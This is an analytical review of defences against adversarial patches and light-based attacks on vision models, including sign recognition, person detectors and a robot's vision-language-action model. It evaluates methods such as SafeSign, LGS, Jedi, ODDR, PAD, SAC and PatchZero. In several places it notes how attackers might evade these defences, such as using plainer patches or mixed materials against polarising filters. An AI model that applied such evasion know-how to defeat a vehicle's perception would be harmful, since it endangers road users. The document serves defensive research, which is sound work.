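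Tsuruoka and colleagues provide a little evidence on masking. They tested PatchCleanser, a certified defence that masks different parts of the image and compares the resulting labels. It failed against their retroreflective patches and substantially reduced accuracy on clean signs. They attribute this to signs carrying information in almost every part, so that a mask may cover the one digit that matters. If they are right, the problem comes as much from small, information-dense targets as from reflected light.

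### SafeSign: repairing the whole sign

*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes SafeSign, a defence built specifically against light-based attacks. SafeSign runs between the camera and the recognition model, so a car maker need not retrain the model or change any hardware. It works on crops of signs scaled to 64 by 64 pixels.

SafeSign trains on pairs of clean and contaminated signs. To make the contaminated ones, the researchers trained a network to produce disturbances that fool a recognition model, and rewarded it for varying them. A grid mask confines each disturbance to certain blocks of the sign, from half the sign down to a sixteenth. With these generated examples, the researchers could train SafeSign without knowing in advance what an attacker's light looks like.

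A second network repairs the sign using several images of it. The network extracts features from each image and weights the colour channels by how useful they are. An attention mechanism, which learns how much each image should contribute, then combines the features into one repaired sign. Average accuracy levelled off at around 95% with six images and fell by 19.9% without the attention mechanism.

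SafeSign redraws the entire sign without marking where the light is, so it doesn't limit cleaning to the smallest necessary region. Its stated training goal is for the recognition model to give the right label, with no term that compares the repaired pixels with the true ones. The network could meet that goal by adding details that lead the model to the right label, whether or not they match the real surface. Feature comparisons suggest that repaired signs resemble clean ones inside the model, but this is the same kind of model that the network was trained to produce correct labels from.

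For the main test, Cao and colleagues simulated infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected graffiti, with 3,000 contaminated images for each. Repair raised the average accuracy of three recognition models to 94.7%, an improvement of 54.8%. The paper does not make clear whether this figure is in percentage points, which would put accuracy without repair at about 40%, or a relative gain, which would put it at about 61%. Running clean signs through the program lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. Training the recognition models on all four effects gave accuracy 13.8% lower than SafeSign's.

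The weak point is that the several views in a set may not show the same sign. Cao and colleagues drew each set at random from all the images of one sign type, so a set might contain six different stop signs. A moving car sees one sign from changing distances, with the light on the same part of it each time. This sampling makes the task easier because it groups images by a label that the car would still have to work out, and because a region contaminated in one image may be intact in the next. In real successive frames, the same region could be damaged in all six.

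The tests also leave out the effects of a real camera on light. The researchers generated the contaminated images from public datasets, and training added disturbances to the pixel values without modelling reflectance. They report no tests on road footage or against an attacker who designs the light to defeat SafeSign. The 54.8% gain therefore shows that a network can learn to undo simulated light patches when it has varied examples of the same sign type, but how much of the gain would remain on the road is unknown.

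### Filters, exposures and maps

Some information is lost when the camera records an image, and software can't restore it. Tsuruoka and colleagues placed one polarising filter on the headlight and a second, turned at right angles to it, on the camera. The first filter makes the headlight's light vibrate in one direction. The retroreflective patch returns the light with that direction unchanged, so the second filter blocks it, while a matt surface scrambles the direction and some of its light gets through.

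The filters cut the attack's success rate against stop signs from 100% to 0% at 15 metres, the only distance tested. Against 65 mph signs, the rate fell to 0% for the detector and 25% for the classifier. The models still recognised every clean sign.

However, each filter removes about half of the light, so even a perfectly matt sign would look only a quarter as bright, which is a problem at night, when light is scarce. The team assumes that ordinary signs scatter light diffusely, but explains elsewhere that signs use retroreflective sheeting to stay visible in the dark. The filters should dim that sheeting too, so tests at longer distances are important. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about this defence, but they suggest that a mixture of materials might get past the filters.

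Yuan and colleagues point out that most commercial cameras already filter out infrared, which makes infrared attacks easy to counter. But an infrared filter doesn't block the glow of fluorescent ink, because the ink absorbs ultraviolet light and emits visible light.

A second, shorter exposure recovers the contrast lost in the clipped highlight. The two surfaces that both reached 255 in the earlier example would give 75 and 125 at a quarter of the exposure. This is the same 3 to 5 ratio as under ordinary light, so it restores the contrast a recognition model needs. The method works for light on a matt surface, but a shorter exposure can't reveal anything beneath an opaque retroreflective patch.

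Wang and colleagues recommend systems that combine different types of sensor, though they tested none. Yuan and colleagues prefer detailed maps that list each sign, because light cannot alter a map. Tsuruoka and colleagues reply that such maps cover few places, cost a lot to maintain and miss temporary signs. They also cite a survey in which 12 of 13 major car makers relied on cameras alone to read signs. Their objection is sound for a map that replaces the camera, but a map that is sometimes out of date could still flag a stop sign that the camera has missed.

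## Which image statistics give a patch away?

A defender who has never seen the attacker's patch can still use the regularities of ordinary photographs to look for it. Brightness usually changes gradually across a surface, so a pixel's neighbours are a good guide to its value. Larger areas often resemble their neighbours too, as in a brick wall. A camera also compresses the whole picture at once with the same settings, so all parts share one compression history. An attacker chooses the patch's pixels for their effect on the victim model, so the patch need not follow these regularities.

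Several defences therefore score each part of the image by how far it departs from one of these regularities, and treat the highest-scoring parts as a patch. These defences need few or no examples of attacks, but they can also flag leaves, lettering and patterned clothes, which depart from the same regularities.

### Steep gradients

In *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), Naseer, Khan and Porikli observed that patch attacks concentrate high-frequency changes, where brightness rises and falls within a few pixels, in one part of the image. The gradient is the size of the difference in brightness between one pixel and the next. Along a wall with values of 120, 121, 121 and 122, the differences are 0 or 1, while in a noisy patch with values of 30, 210, 90 and 240, they are 180, 120 and 150.

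Their method, LGS, computes the gradient at every pixel and rescales the results to a common range. It then moves a window across the image, marks the blocks where steep gradients are densest, and smooths the gradients there before the victim model runs. Jing and colleagues tested LGS with blocks 30 pixels wide and a threshold of 0.1. Averaging over blocks protects isolated edges. If the side of a door crosses such a block as a line one pixel wide with the maximum gradient of 1, the block's average is only 1/30, or about 0.03, which is below the threshold.

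LGS works very well on noise. In the same tests, it raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 3.84% to 96.06% under a noise patch 100 pixels wide, but only from 60.70% to 61.34% under one of the naturalistic patches. A picture of an animal has smooth areas inside its outlines, and in Jing and colleagues' example, LGS removed edge lines but left the rest of the patch in place.

### Entropy

Jedi, which Tarchoun and colleagues presented in 2023, measures how varied the pixel values are instead of how steeply they change. The measure is entropy,

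$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of pixels in a window that have the value $v$. Take a window of 8 by 8 pixels, or 64 in all. If half of them have the value 40 and half the value 200, each share is 1/2 and the entropy is 1 bit. If all 64 values differ, each share is 1/64 and the entropy is $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, the most that a window of this size can have. A blank wall scores 0.

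Foliage has high entropy because a small window may contain sunlit leaves, shaded leaves, twigs and bits of sky. If 32 different pixel values each occur twice in the window, the entropy is 5 bits. A patch printed in equal shares of four flat colours has an entropy of 2 bits. A threshold of 4 bits would mark the tree and miss the patch.

Entropy also ignores how the pixels are arranged, so a smooth ramp of 64 pixels, each a different shade of grey, gets the same 6 bits as those pixels in random order. LGS would not flag the ramp, because neighbouring pixels differ only slightly.

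Jedi first slides a window over the image to make a heat map of entropy. *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on detecting several patches at once, gives pseudocode for the next steps. Jedi computes a threshold from the heat map and the entropy statistics of clean images, then sets everything below the threshold to zero. The remaining high-entropy spots rarely cover a whole patch, so an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a complete shape from partial input, fills in the rest. Jedi then applies a second threshold to turn the autoencoder's output into a mask, and fills the masked area from its surroundings.

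According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Jedi's designers found high entropy even in naturalistic patches. They reported that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average and undoes up to 94% of successful attacks. Jing and colleagues had much less success with it. The default settings did poorly, so they tuned them for some patches, and they object that a defender can't set the threshold without knowing the entropy distributions of clean images and patches. In their tests, Jedi failed to locate APRICOT's printed patches at all. The attack success rate still fell, which they attribute to the resizing that the autoencoder requires. A lower attack success rate is therefore poor evidence that a statistic has located a patch.

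### Fragments unlike the rest of the picture

A defender can also compare the parts of an image with one another, without assuming what a patch looks like. *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) cuts the image into overlapping squares 20 pixels wide, with a new square starting every 10 pixels. A 416 by 416 pixel image gives 1,600 squares, and each becomes a list of 1,200 numbers (400 pixels in three colours).

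ODDR then uses an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers. Each tree in the forest picks one of the 1,200 numbers at random, picks a random cut-off, and divides the fragments into those above and those below. It keeps dividing until each fragment is alone or the tree reaches its maximum height. An unusual fragment tends to end up alone after few cuts. With $h$ as the number of cuts and $E(h)$ as its average over all trees, the anomaly score is

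$$s = 2^{-E(h)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2\,(\ln(n-1) + 0.577) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here $c(n)$ is the average number of cuts expected among $n$ fragments. Each tree uses a random 30% of the fragments, or 480 in this example, so $c$ is about 11.5. A fragment that takes 11.5 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores 0.79.

An image in which nearly all fragments score about 0.5 probably contains no outliers, but ODDR uses only the order of the scores. With the settings that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used, it labels the top 15 to 20% of fragments (240 to 320 of the 1,600) as outliers in every image, including clean ones. To protect clean images, it relies on the next step, which discards outliers that do not form a cluster of at least 20 to 30 fragments. It then centres a square mask on the highest-scoring fragment of each remaining cluster and reduces the detail inside the mask. One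 person in front of a plain wall could form such a cluster, and a patterned coat that fills much of the picture might not be rare enough to stand out.

The tests on naturalistic patches gave mixed results. On INRIA-Person, AP was 65% with ODDR, 63% with Jedi and 55% with LGS, but Jedi undid slightly more of the successful attacks than ODDR (51% against 47%). The paper's text describes ODDR's result as 65% higher than LGS's, but the table shows a difference of 10 percentage points. ODDR was clearly better than Jedi only on the indoor CASIA images, with an AP of 87.5% against 67%.

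In January 2026, members of the same group published a lighter version for small onboard computers, *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026). PatchBlock uses chunks about 50 pixels wide and treats only the top 1% as outliers. It replaces the random cuts with cuts at the value that best separates the chunks into two compact groups, so the trees need fewer cuts. It takes 0.32 seconds per image, compared with 0.43 for ODDR and 1.13 for Jedi.

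PatchBlock also uses mutual information, which measures how much the pixel values in one area reveal about those in another. The researchers compare each chunk only with its neighbours, arguing that dependence in natural images is mostly local. This cuts the calculation from about 250 to 60 milliseconds. They report that chunks overlapping a patch have abnormally high mutual information. Their diagram puts this measurement in the outlier stage, but the pseudocode omits it and passes plain image chunks to the forest, so it is unclear how much the measurement contributes.

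The evidence on person detection is also thin. On INRIA-Person, the published scores are 100% without a patch, 14.28% with one and 92.86% after PatchBlock. These match 14/14, 2/14 and 13/14, which suggests a very small test set.

### Contrast at several scales

In April 2026 Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, measured contrast separately at fine and coarse scales. Their program converts the image to greyscale, with values from 0 to 1, and divides it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. For a block with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, it computes

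$$D^h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \quad D^v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \quad D^d = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

and combines them into one intensity, $F = \sqrt{(D^h)^2 + (D^v)^2 + (D^d)^2}$. If the left column is 0.2 and the right column 0.8, then $D^h = 0.6$, the other two are 0 and $F = 0.6$. A patch of sky with columns of 0.50 and 0.52 gives 0.02. The program averages $F$ over neighbouring blocks and marks places where it exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a sustained side-to-side step of about 43 grey levels out of 255.

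The program also computes $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d)$ for every block. These sums form a half-size copy of the image, and the program repeats the calculation on that copy, so the second level compares areas within blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and the third within blocks of 8 by 8. The threshold doubles at each level because the sums double the brightness. The program masks every pixel marked at any level, then blurs the masked areas. This method, a form of wavelet transform, is called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD).

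Several levels are necessary because the same pattern moves to a finer scale as the person walks away from the camera. Too many levels hurt detection because the outline of a small person then counts as suspicious contrast. With a single mask built from one to five levels, AP under a patch attack was 75.67%, 81.46%, 78.91%, 67.30% and 58.99%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the detector on several versions of the image, cleaned with zero to three levels, and merge the boxes, which raises AP to 88.00%. They also used adversarial training on the detector in these tests because the thresholds can miss a low-contrast pattern.

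They also tried a Fourier transform, which records the frequencies in an image but not where they occur. AP was 55.50%, practically the same as without masking (55.46%). Evidently, detecting high frequencies somewhere in the image is not enough to find a patch, and the defence must also locate them.

The evidence that the spectrum gives patches away comes from a small comparison. Zhang and colleagues made five patterns with each of two attacks and compared them with 16 random crops from INRIA-Person photographs. The patterns from both attacks had more contrast than the crops at the five finest of six levels. However, neither attack is designed to produce natural-looking patterns, and 16 random crops of street scenes may include very little foliage or patterned clothing.

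In video of people wearing adversarial clothes, which of two defences worked better depended on the pattern. ASD without adversarial training raised AP from 0.23% to 85.94% for a garish texture, but only from 5.94% to 18.95% for a camouflage design limited to four colours, which keeps the contrast low. With LGS, AP was 0.44% for the garish texture and 98.83% for the camouflage.

### PAD: two clues and a set of outlines

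PAD, the program by Jing and colleagues, builds its heat map by combining one based on mutual information with one based on differences in compression history.

To make the first heat map, PAD slides a window across the image and calculates its mutual information with the windows above, below, left and right of it:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares of each pixel value in the two windows, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of each pair of values. If the windows are unrelated, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$ and the result is 0. The window's heat value is the average over its four neighbours.

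The second heat map relies on JPEG compression, which describes small blocks of the image by the strengths of various wave patterns and rounds each strength to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 10, JPEG stores a strength of 37 as 4 and decodes it as 40. Compressing the image again with the same step leaves it at 40. If someone then pastes in a patch that has a strength of 37 and never went through this compression, recompression changes the patch's strength to 40. The squared change is 9 in the patch and 0 in the rest of the photograph.

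The original compression settings are unknown, so PAD recompresses the image at several quality levels and measures how much each pixel changes. The patch changes more than the rest of the photograph when the trial quality is close to the photograph's, and less when it is close to the patch's own. PAD smooths the map of these changes to reduce the influence of texture.

It then rescales both maps to run from 0 to 255, averages them with equal weight, and sets the lowest 80% of values to zero. The threshold adapts to each image, but about a fifth of the pixels always remain. In a 416 by 416 pixel image, that is roughly 34,600 pixels, nearly ten times the area of a patch 60 pixels wide.

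A clean-up step removes much of this surplus. An "opening" shrinks every surviving area and grows it back, which deletes specks and thin bridges. A "closing" grows the areas and then shrinks them, which fills small holes. PAD applies an opening, a closing and another opening. By the formula in Jing and colleagues' supplement, the basic tool for these operations is about 5 pixels wide for an image of this size, and the one for the first opening is about 10. In clean images the surviving areas are usually scattered, so this step removes most of them. AP on clean images fell by at most 0.34 percentage points on the three main detectors.

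PAD then uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to outline regions of the image, and blacks out each region if the hot area covers more than half of it. This gives the mask a clean border, because a board or sticker usually has its own outline, but it can also magnify a mistake. If a person occupies 20,000 pixels and 10,500 of them (52.5%) are hot, PAD blacks out the whole person. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with printed patches, PAD found and removed patches but also tended to mistake people for patches, and several defences that it had beaten on digital images did better than it.

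### High or low mutual information?

PAD's explanation of its first heat map conflicts with its equations. Jing and colleagues argue that a patch is unrelated to its surroundings, so its mutual information with neighbouring windows should be low. But the heat value is the mutual information itself, not its negative, and the threshold deletes low values. Unless the released code inverts the map, a step the paper doesn't mention, PAD keeps the windows that share the most information with their neighbours. PatchBlock reports that patches have abnormally high mutual information, which agrees with PAD's equations but contradicts its explanation.

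High mutual information on a patch makes some sense, because the mutual information of two windows can't exceed the entropy of either. A blank sky has an entropy of 0, so its mutual information is the lowest possible, and PAD would remove the sky first if it treated low values as signs of a patch.

Small windows also inflate the estimate. Take two 64-pixel windows of unrelated noise in which no value repeats, and pair the pixels that are in the same position. There are 64 different pairs, each with a share of 1/64, so the formula gives

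$$\log_2 \frac{1/64}{(1/64)(1/64)} = 6 \text{ bits}$$

This is the maximum, although the windows are unrelated. Each value in one window happens to occur with exactly one value in the other, and with so few pixels, coincidence and dependence give the same result. Larger windows help only slowly, because a 50-by-50-pixel window supplies 2,500 pairs, while two 8-bit values have 65,536 possible combinations.

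As published, the first map probably behaves much like an entropy map and also gives foliage a high score. If high values are suspicious, the correlation between neighbouring pieces of background makes the background look more suspicious, which weakens the argument that this correlation helps PAD cope with busy backgrounds. The map may still be useful, but an attacker trying to avoid it would make the patch plainer instead of matching it to its surroundings.

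*Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, a later defence, also uses a heat map based on mutual information but adds an edge map to locate the patch's boundary.

### How many patches PAD finds

Jing and colleagues count a patch as found if the defence's mask covers at least half of it, and call the share of patches found the localisation recall. They compared PAD with Jedi and with SAC, the trained segmentation network from *Segment and Complete*, on images made to fool Faster R-CNN. The results, in per cent, were:

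| Patch | SAC | Jedi | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 75 pixels wide | 100.00 | 9.38 | 100.00 |
| Noise, 100 pixels wide | 100.00 | 40.63 | 100.00 |
| Conspicuous printable patches (mean of three) | 35.8 | 32.5 | 78.9 |
| Naturalistic patch P1 | 1.33 | 27.30 | 31.16 |
| Naturalistic patch P2 | 0.00 | 33.16 | 66.97 |
| Naturalistic patch P4 | 29.69 | 34.75 | 81.49 |
| All naturalistic patches (mean of six) | 5.6 | 33.1 | 65.9 |

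PAD finds about twice as many naturalistic patches as Jedi, but it still misses a third of them, and for P1 it misses more than two thirds. Some of the patches it misses are tiny and on distant people. The measure does not account for mask size, so a defence that blacked out the whole image would score 100%. Jing and colleagues reply that such a defence would ruin detection, whereas PAD had the highest AP in nearly all their tests.

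The researchers then ran PAD with only one of its two heat maps. These are the AP scores on YOLOv8n, in per cent, with the mean added:

| Heat map | OBJ (printable) | Upper (printable) | P3 | P4 | P5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information only | 78.6 | 86.7 | 76.3 | 77.4 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| Recompression only | 86.3 | 89.8 | 76.1 | 85.4 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| Both | 87.5 | 88.9 | 78.7 | 85.4 | 81.5 | 84.4 |

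Recompression contributes most of the result, and adding mutual information raises the mean by less than half a point. Recompression is also the clue most likely to fail outside the laboratory. A patch pasted in by software has its own compression history, but a camera captures a printed patch with the rest of the scene and compresses them as one picture.

Jing and colleagues acknowledge that differences in image quality may be weaker in physical attacks and write that mutual information then becomes the better clue, but their ablation covers only digital patches. PAD did work on printed patches. On the APRICOT development photographs, it reduced the targeted success rate against Faster R-CNN to 2.27%, within about 0.1 percentage points of the rate for a version of SAC trained on APRICOT images. They also filmed nine printed patches of their own, and PAD did better than both SAC and Jedi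 on 1,100 frames selected because the attacks worked relatively well in them. They kept the equal weighting of the two maps for this test.

Distance also causes problems for all methods that use windows. In the camera example used earlier, a board 40 cm wide spans only about 16 pixels at 9 metres. It fills 28% of one of LGS's 30-pixel blocks and 10% of a 50-pixel chunk in PatchBlock, so the score mostly reflects the background. The patch is also less effective at that range, which limits the harm.

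### Why naturalistic patches escape

Earlier work, including LGS and the trained detector NAPGuard, was based on the view that a patch's adversarial character lies mainly in its high frequencies. This would explain why naturalistic patches are hard to find, since their fine detail resembles that of the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues dispute this view. They compared frequency histograms for patches from five attacks and found little difference in the high frequencies between naturalistic patches and the rest. They conclude that naturalistic patches are hard to find because of the data distribution, meaning the overall range of appearances a patch can have.

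Their evidence for the second claim is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To calculate it, one passes two sets of pictures through a standard image network, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the network's features for each set, and measures the distance between the two distributions. Conspicuous patches from different attacks were close to one another, while naturalistic patches were further away.

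The histograms count against the simplest form of the older view, that naturalistic patches have less fine detail. But they add up the frequencies in a whole patch, and two images can have the same total with the detail arranged quite differently. Similar histograms for two kinds of patch also don't show whether naturalistic patches differ from the scenes around them, which is the most important comparison because a defence has to tell the patch from its background.

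The FID scores are harder to interpret. The text describes them as distances between patches and clean samples, but the caption describes them as distances between patches, and the conclusion fits the caption. Distance from other patches can explain why a network trained on conspicuous patches misses naturalistic ones. It doesn't show that naturalistic patches are close to ordinary images, which would make them hard to detect even for a method without such training. The sample may also be very small, since the benchmark has only about seven patches per attack. FID normally compares 2,048 features, far too many to estimate reliably from so few images. A difference in FID also can't rule out frequency content as a cause, because frequency content is part of the distributions being compared.

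The recall figures from Jing and colleagues are better evidence for the distribution view, at least for trained detectors. SAC's recall falls from 35.8% on conspicuous printable patches to 5.6% on naturalistic ones, while the recall of Jedi, which is entropy-based, stays at about 33%. Entropy is a poor clue to both kinds, but no worse for natural-looking patches.

The benchmark's AP scores support the same conclusion after adjusting for attack strength. PAD raised AP by 36.98 points under the conspicuous T-SEA patches and by 9.67 and 13.36 points under two naturalistic attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, which had lowered AP less and so left less to restore. Assuming a perfect repair would bring AP to 90 in each case, PAD recovered 69% of the loss under T-SEA, 59% under GNAP and 71% under DM-NAP. SAC recovered about 23% under T-SEA and almost nothing under the other two.

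None of these comparisons includes the ordinary pictures that naturalistic patches imitate. A harmless photograph of a dog printed on a shirt also has an abrupt border, busy texture and no connection with the street behind it. If a defence marks that photograph as readily as a naturalistic patch, its score can't be used to tell whether a printed picture is adversarial.

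## Can a neural network be made to point out the patch?

A neural network can mark patches almost perfectly when they resemble those in its training data, but its results on unfamiliar patches range from good to almost useless. One approach is to train a network on images with known patches. Another is to monitor the model under attack, because a patch can only work by disturbing that model's calculations. Depending on the method, the user gets an alarm, a marked region or a corrected output.

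### Networks that mark pixels

SAC, the trained segmenter from *Segment and Complete*, gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a patch and marks those above 0.5. It uses a U-Net, a network that first shrinks the image to gather context and then expands the result back to full size. For a pixel whose true mask value is $m$ and whose estimated probability is $\hat m$, the training penalty is

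$$-\big[m\log\hat m + (1-m)\log(1-\hat m)\big]$$

A patch pixel assigned a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one assigned 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training examples are easy to produce because the program that pastes in each patch can also record its exact location. SAC's designers generated 55,000 such images for each dataset, with patches 100 pixels wide.

The segmenter then goes through self-adversarial training, in which a program computes the patch that most increases the segmenter's error, pastes it in at a random position and trains the segmenter to find it. This requires neither the victim model nor labels for the objects in the scene. The training is meant to make the segmenter recognise anything patch-like, rather than only the patterns that fool one detector.

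Self-adversarial training made a large difference on COCO's everyday photographs. With patches optimised against the detector and SAC together, AP averaged over all object categories was 14.4% without a defence, 18.7% with the basic segmenter and 40.5% after self-adversarial training. A final step that fills out the mask to a square raised it to 44.0%. On xView, a set of overhead images, self-adversarial training added only about 4 points. SAC did not change the score on clean images in either dataset.

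For printed patches, SAC's designers trained it on APRICOT's test photographs and tried it on the 138 development photographs, which show different patches. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 7.97% to 2.17%. That is a drop from 11 successful attacks to 3, so the result depends on eight photographs.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, also mark individual pixels, but with a larger segmentation network. They enlarge the mask slightly and fill the masked area with the dataset's average colour. They train the patch detector in two stages, starting with patches that target only the victim model. When the detector starts to converge, they switch to patches that target both the victim model and the detector, and recompute them at every training step. These patches would be of little use at the start because an untrained detector would give the attacking program random guidance.

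On a set of aerial photographs, PatchZero found 99.8% of the patch pixels, and 99.1% of the pixels it marked belonged to a patch. On clean images, it wrongly marked about five pixels in a million. Images repaired with its mask were nearly as useful as those repaired with the true mask. In a test with Faster R-CNN, average precision was 6.5% without a defence, 41.5% with PatchZero and 43.0% with the true mask. PatchZero can still miss a patch whose texture resembles the background, and a few patch pixels left at the border can be enough to affect the result.

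### A patch category for the detector

*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) adds "patch" to the categories that YOLOv2 can detect. For each candidate box, YOLOv2 outputs five numbers for position, size and confidence, plus one per category. With 20 categories that makes 25 numbers, and the new version, Ad-YOLO, outputs 26. It can detect a person and a patch in overlapping boxes, so it corrects the output directly, without a mask or a repaired image. This takes almost no extra computing time, but the user has to replace the detector, whereas SAC and PatchZero process the image before passing it to an existing one.

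To get varied training patches, Ji and colleagues ran Thys and colleagues' attack against four successive versions of YOLOv2, retraining the detector on new patches between versions. They ran the attack five times against each version, saved ten patches from each run, and used 160 of the 200 patches for training. They then made new patches against the finished Ad-YOLO. Its AP for people was 80.31%, compared with 33.93% for the ordinary YOLOv2 under patches made against it. On clean photographs, Ad-YOLO scored about 1.2 points lower than YOLOv2.

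Ad-YOLO was trained only on patches for hiding attacks. When Zheng and colleagues tested it with a patch that makes detectors report a nonexistent person, Ad-YOLO gave almost no protection on YOLOv2 and made results slightly worse on the other five detectors. Ad-YOLO also labelled the patch as a person.

NAPGuard is a separate detector that draws boxes around patches, mainly naturalistic ones. Zheng and colleagues train it with "aggressive feature aligned learning", which, as the name suggests, steers it towards the features that make a patch adversarial. When the detector is in use, "natural feature suppressed inference" reduces the influence of natural-looking features.

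Even with these steps, NAPGuard worked better against conspicuous patches than naturalistic ones. In the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that it raised AP by 42.64 points under T-SEA but only by 7.78 and 2.78 points under the naturalistic attacks GNAP and DM-NAP. Those two attacks had lowered AP less to begin with, so there was less to recover, but NAPGuard also located their patches less accurately. Its IoU, pooled over all images, was 77% for T-SEA, 11% for GNAP and 35% for DM-NAP.

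Zheng and colleagues also write that NAPGuard does worse on irregular patches because it draws only rectangular boxes. Their scores give little support to this claim. AP was 78.54 with a square patch, 75.49 with a round one and 74.09 with a dog-shaped one, but only 52.21 with AdvCloak, which is rectangular. The attacks also differ in strength, so the scores don't isolate the effect of shape.

### Locating and repairing together

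SAC and PatchZero leave a blank area where the patch was. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, built a network for traffic signs that finds the patch and redraws what it covers. An encoder extracts features from the image, and two branches use them to produce the mask. One traces the patch's edge, where the appearance doesn't match its surroundings. The other looks for the region with abnormally high values in the deeper features.

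A third branch then repairs the region by matching the mean and spread of its features to those in a narrow band around the patch, and filling in the content. During training, the researchers penalise differences from the clean sign in both the pixels and the features of a standard image network, because a repair can look right and still mislead a classifier. They also increase the penalty for missed patch pixels, because a patch usually covers less than 3% of the picture, and a network that marked nothing would still label over 97% of the pixels correctly.

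Locating a patch turned out to conflict with redrawing the sign, because locating reduces the features to something close to yes or no and redrawing requires detail. Chen and Wei therefore train the parts in turn and use the predicted masks to guide the repair.

The average accuracy gain of 57% given in the abstract is in percentage points. Accuracy rose from 29.7% to 87.1%, averaged over three attacks on each of three classifiers, with patches covering 5% of the image. But the test set had only 800 images, and the researchers trained the network on examples of the same attacks. They write that the benefit drops sharply if a patch's shape is very different from those in training or its edges are smoother. Patches of light often have soft edges, so this method may not suit them.

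### Reading the victim model's own responses

A patch that changes a classifier's answer must have a strong influence on it, and one can measure that influence pixel by pixel. If $f$ is the score for the chosen label and $x_i$ the value of pixel $i$, the pixel's saliency is

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The gradient of a network's score with respect to a pixel measures how much the score changes for a small change in that pixel. The values for all pixels form a saliency map. In 2018, Jamie Hayes proposed a defence that looks for unusually dense areas in this map, tidies their outlines and covers them. The defence produces both the suspected patch region and a repaired image.

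However, the object the classifier is meant to recognise is also salient, so Hayes's method can cover that instead of the patch. In Chen and Wei's tests, the method lowered one classifier's accuracy on clean signs from 97.0% to 81.9%. On attacked signs, accuracy ranged from 11% to 87%, depending on the classifier, the attack and the patch size.

Jujutsu, a later defence for classifiers, also checks the salient region by copying it into a different image and running the classifier again. If the classifier gives this image the same label as the original, Jujutsu treats the region as a patch and fills it in from its surroundings. This is a good test for patches like the toaster sticker, which work in any scene, but a patch made for one photograph may lose its effect when moved and so go undetected.

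Zmask looks at activations, the intermediate values inside the victim model. It compares each activation $a$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for clean images:

$$z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If an activation normally averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 5 has a Z-score of 6, which is far outside the usual range. Zmask masks the pixels that correspond to such unusually high activations.

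The benefit depends heavily on the victim model. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, Zmask raised AP by about 49 points on YOLOv3 but by only 26 on DDETR, a transformer-based detector, while SAC raised it by more than 40 points on both. Zmask may have had an advantage in these tests because Zheng and colleagues initialised it on the test sets of INRIA-Person and COCO, which also supplied the photographs for the attacked images.

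DetectorGuard produces only an alarm. It uses a second network that processes the image in small windows and maps objectness, an estimate of where objects are present. If this map shows an object where the detector has reported none, DetectorGuard raises the alarm. For example, when a patch on the chest hides a whole person from the detector, the head and legs may still register in their own windows. The small windows limit how much of the map a patch can corrupt, which makes a formal guarantee possible.

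The alarm doesn't show where the patch is or restore the missing person. It only covers hiding attacks, and an ordinary detection error could also trigger it.

### Suppressing a patch inside a robot's model

In *Detect and Suppress* (October 2026), Horiba, Aoki and colleagues described a defence that alters the model's internal values and leaves the image unchanged. They worked with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. They then switched a patch on and off during robot tasks and found a feature that became active when the patch was present.

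A second, very simple classifier, called a linear probe, estimates from the model's internal values whether a patch is in view. If the probe raises an alarm, the defence subtracts part of the suspicious feature:

$$\tilde h = h - g\,\lambda\,z\,d$$

Here $h$ is the list of internal values for one piece of the input, $z$ is the feature's strength (not a Z-score) and $d$ is its direction. The gate $g$ is 1 during an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the feature to remove. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.3 worked best in a separate test. The system gets an alarm and an altered movement, but not the patch's location.

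The probe caught 82% to 85% of the attacked moments and raised a false alarm in less than 1% of clean ones. Suppression helped much less. The table shows how often two models completed their tasks, in per cent, with 500 attempts per figure:

| Model and condition | No defence | Suppression on alarm | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no patch | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 |
| π0.5, patch appears 3 times | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 |
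| π0.5, patch appears 10 times | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| SmolVLA, no patch | 41.4 | 36.6 | 19.0 |
| SmolVLA, patch appears 3 times | 18.6 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| SmolVLA, patch appears 10 times | 6.2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

The largest gain is 6.4 points, out of 28.4 lost to the attack. The gains on SmolVLA are five and seven extra successes in 500 attempts, which could easily be chance, and the defence reduced successes by 24 when there was no patch. In the condition with the largest gain, a perfect alarm, triggered exactly when the patch was present, gave a success rate of 29.2%. This was lower than with the imperfect probe, so differences of about 3 points are probably noise.

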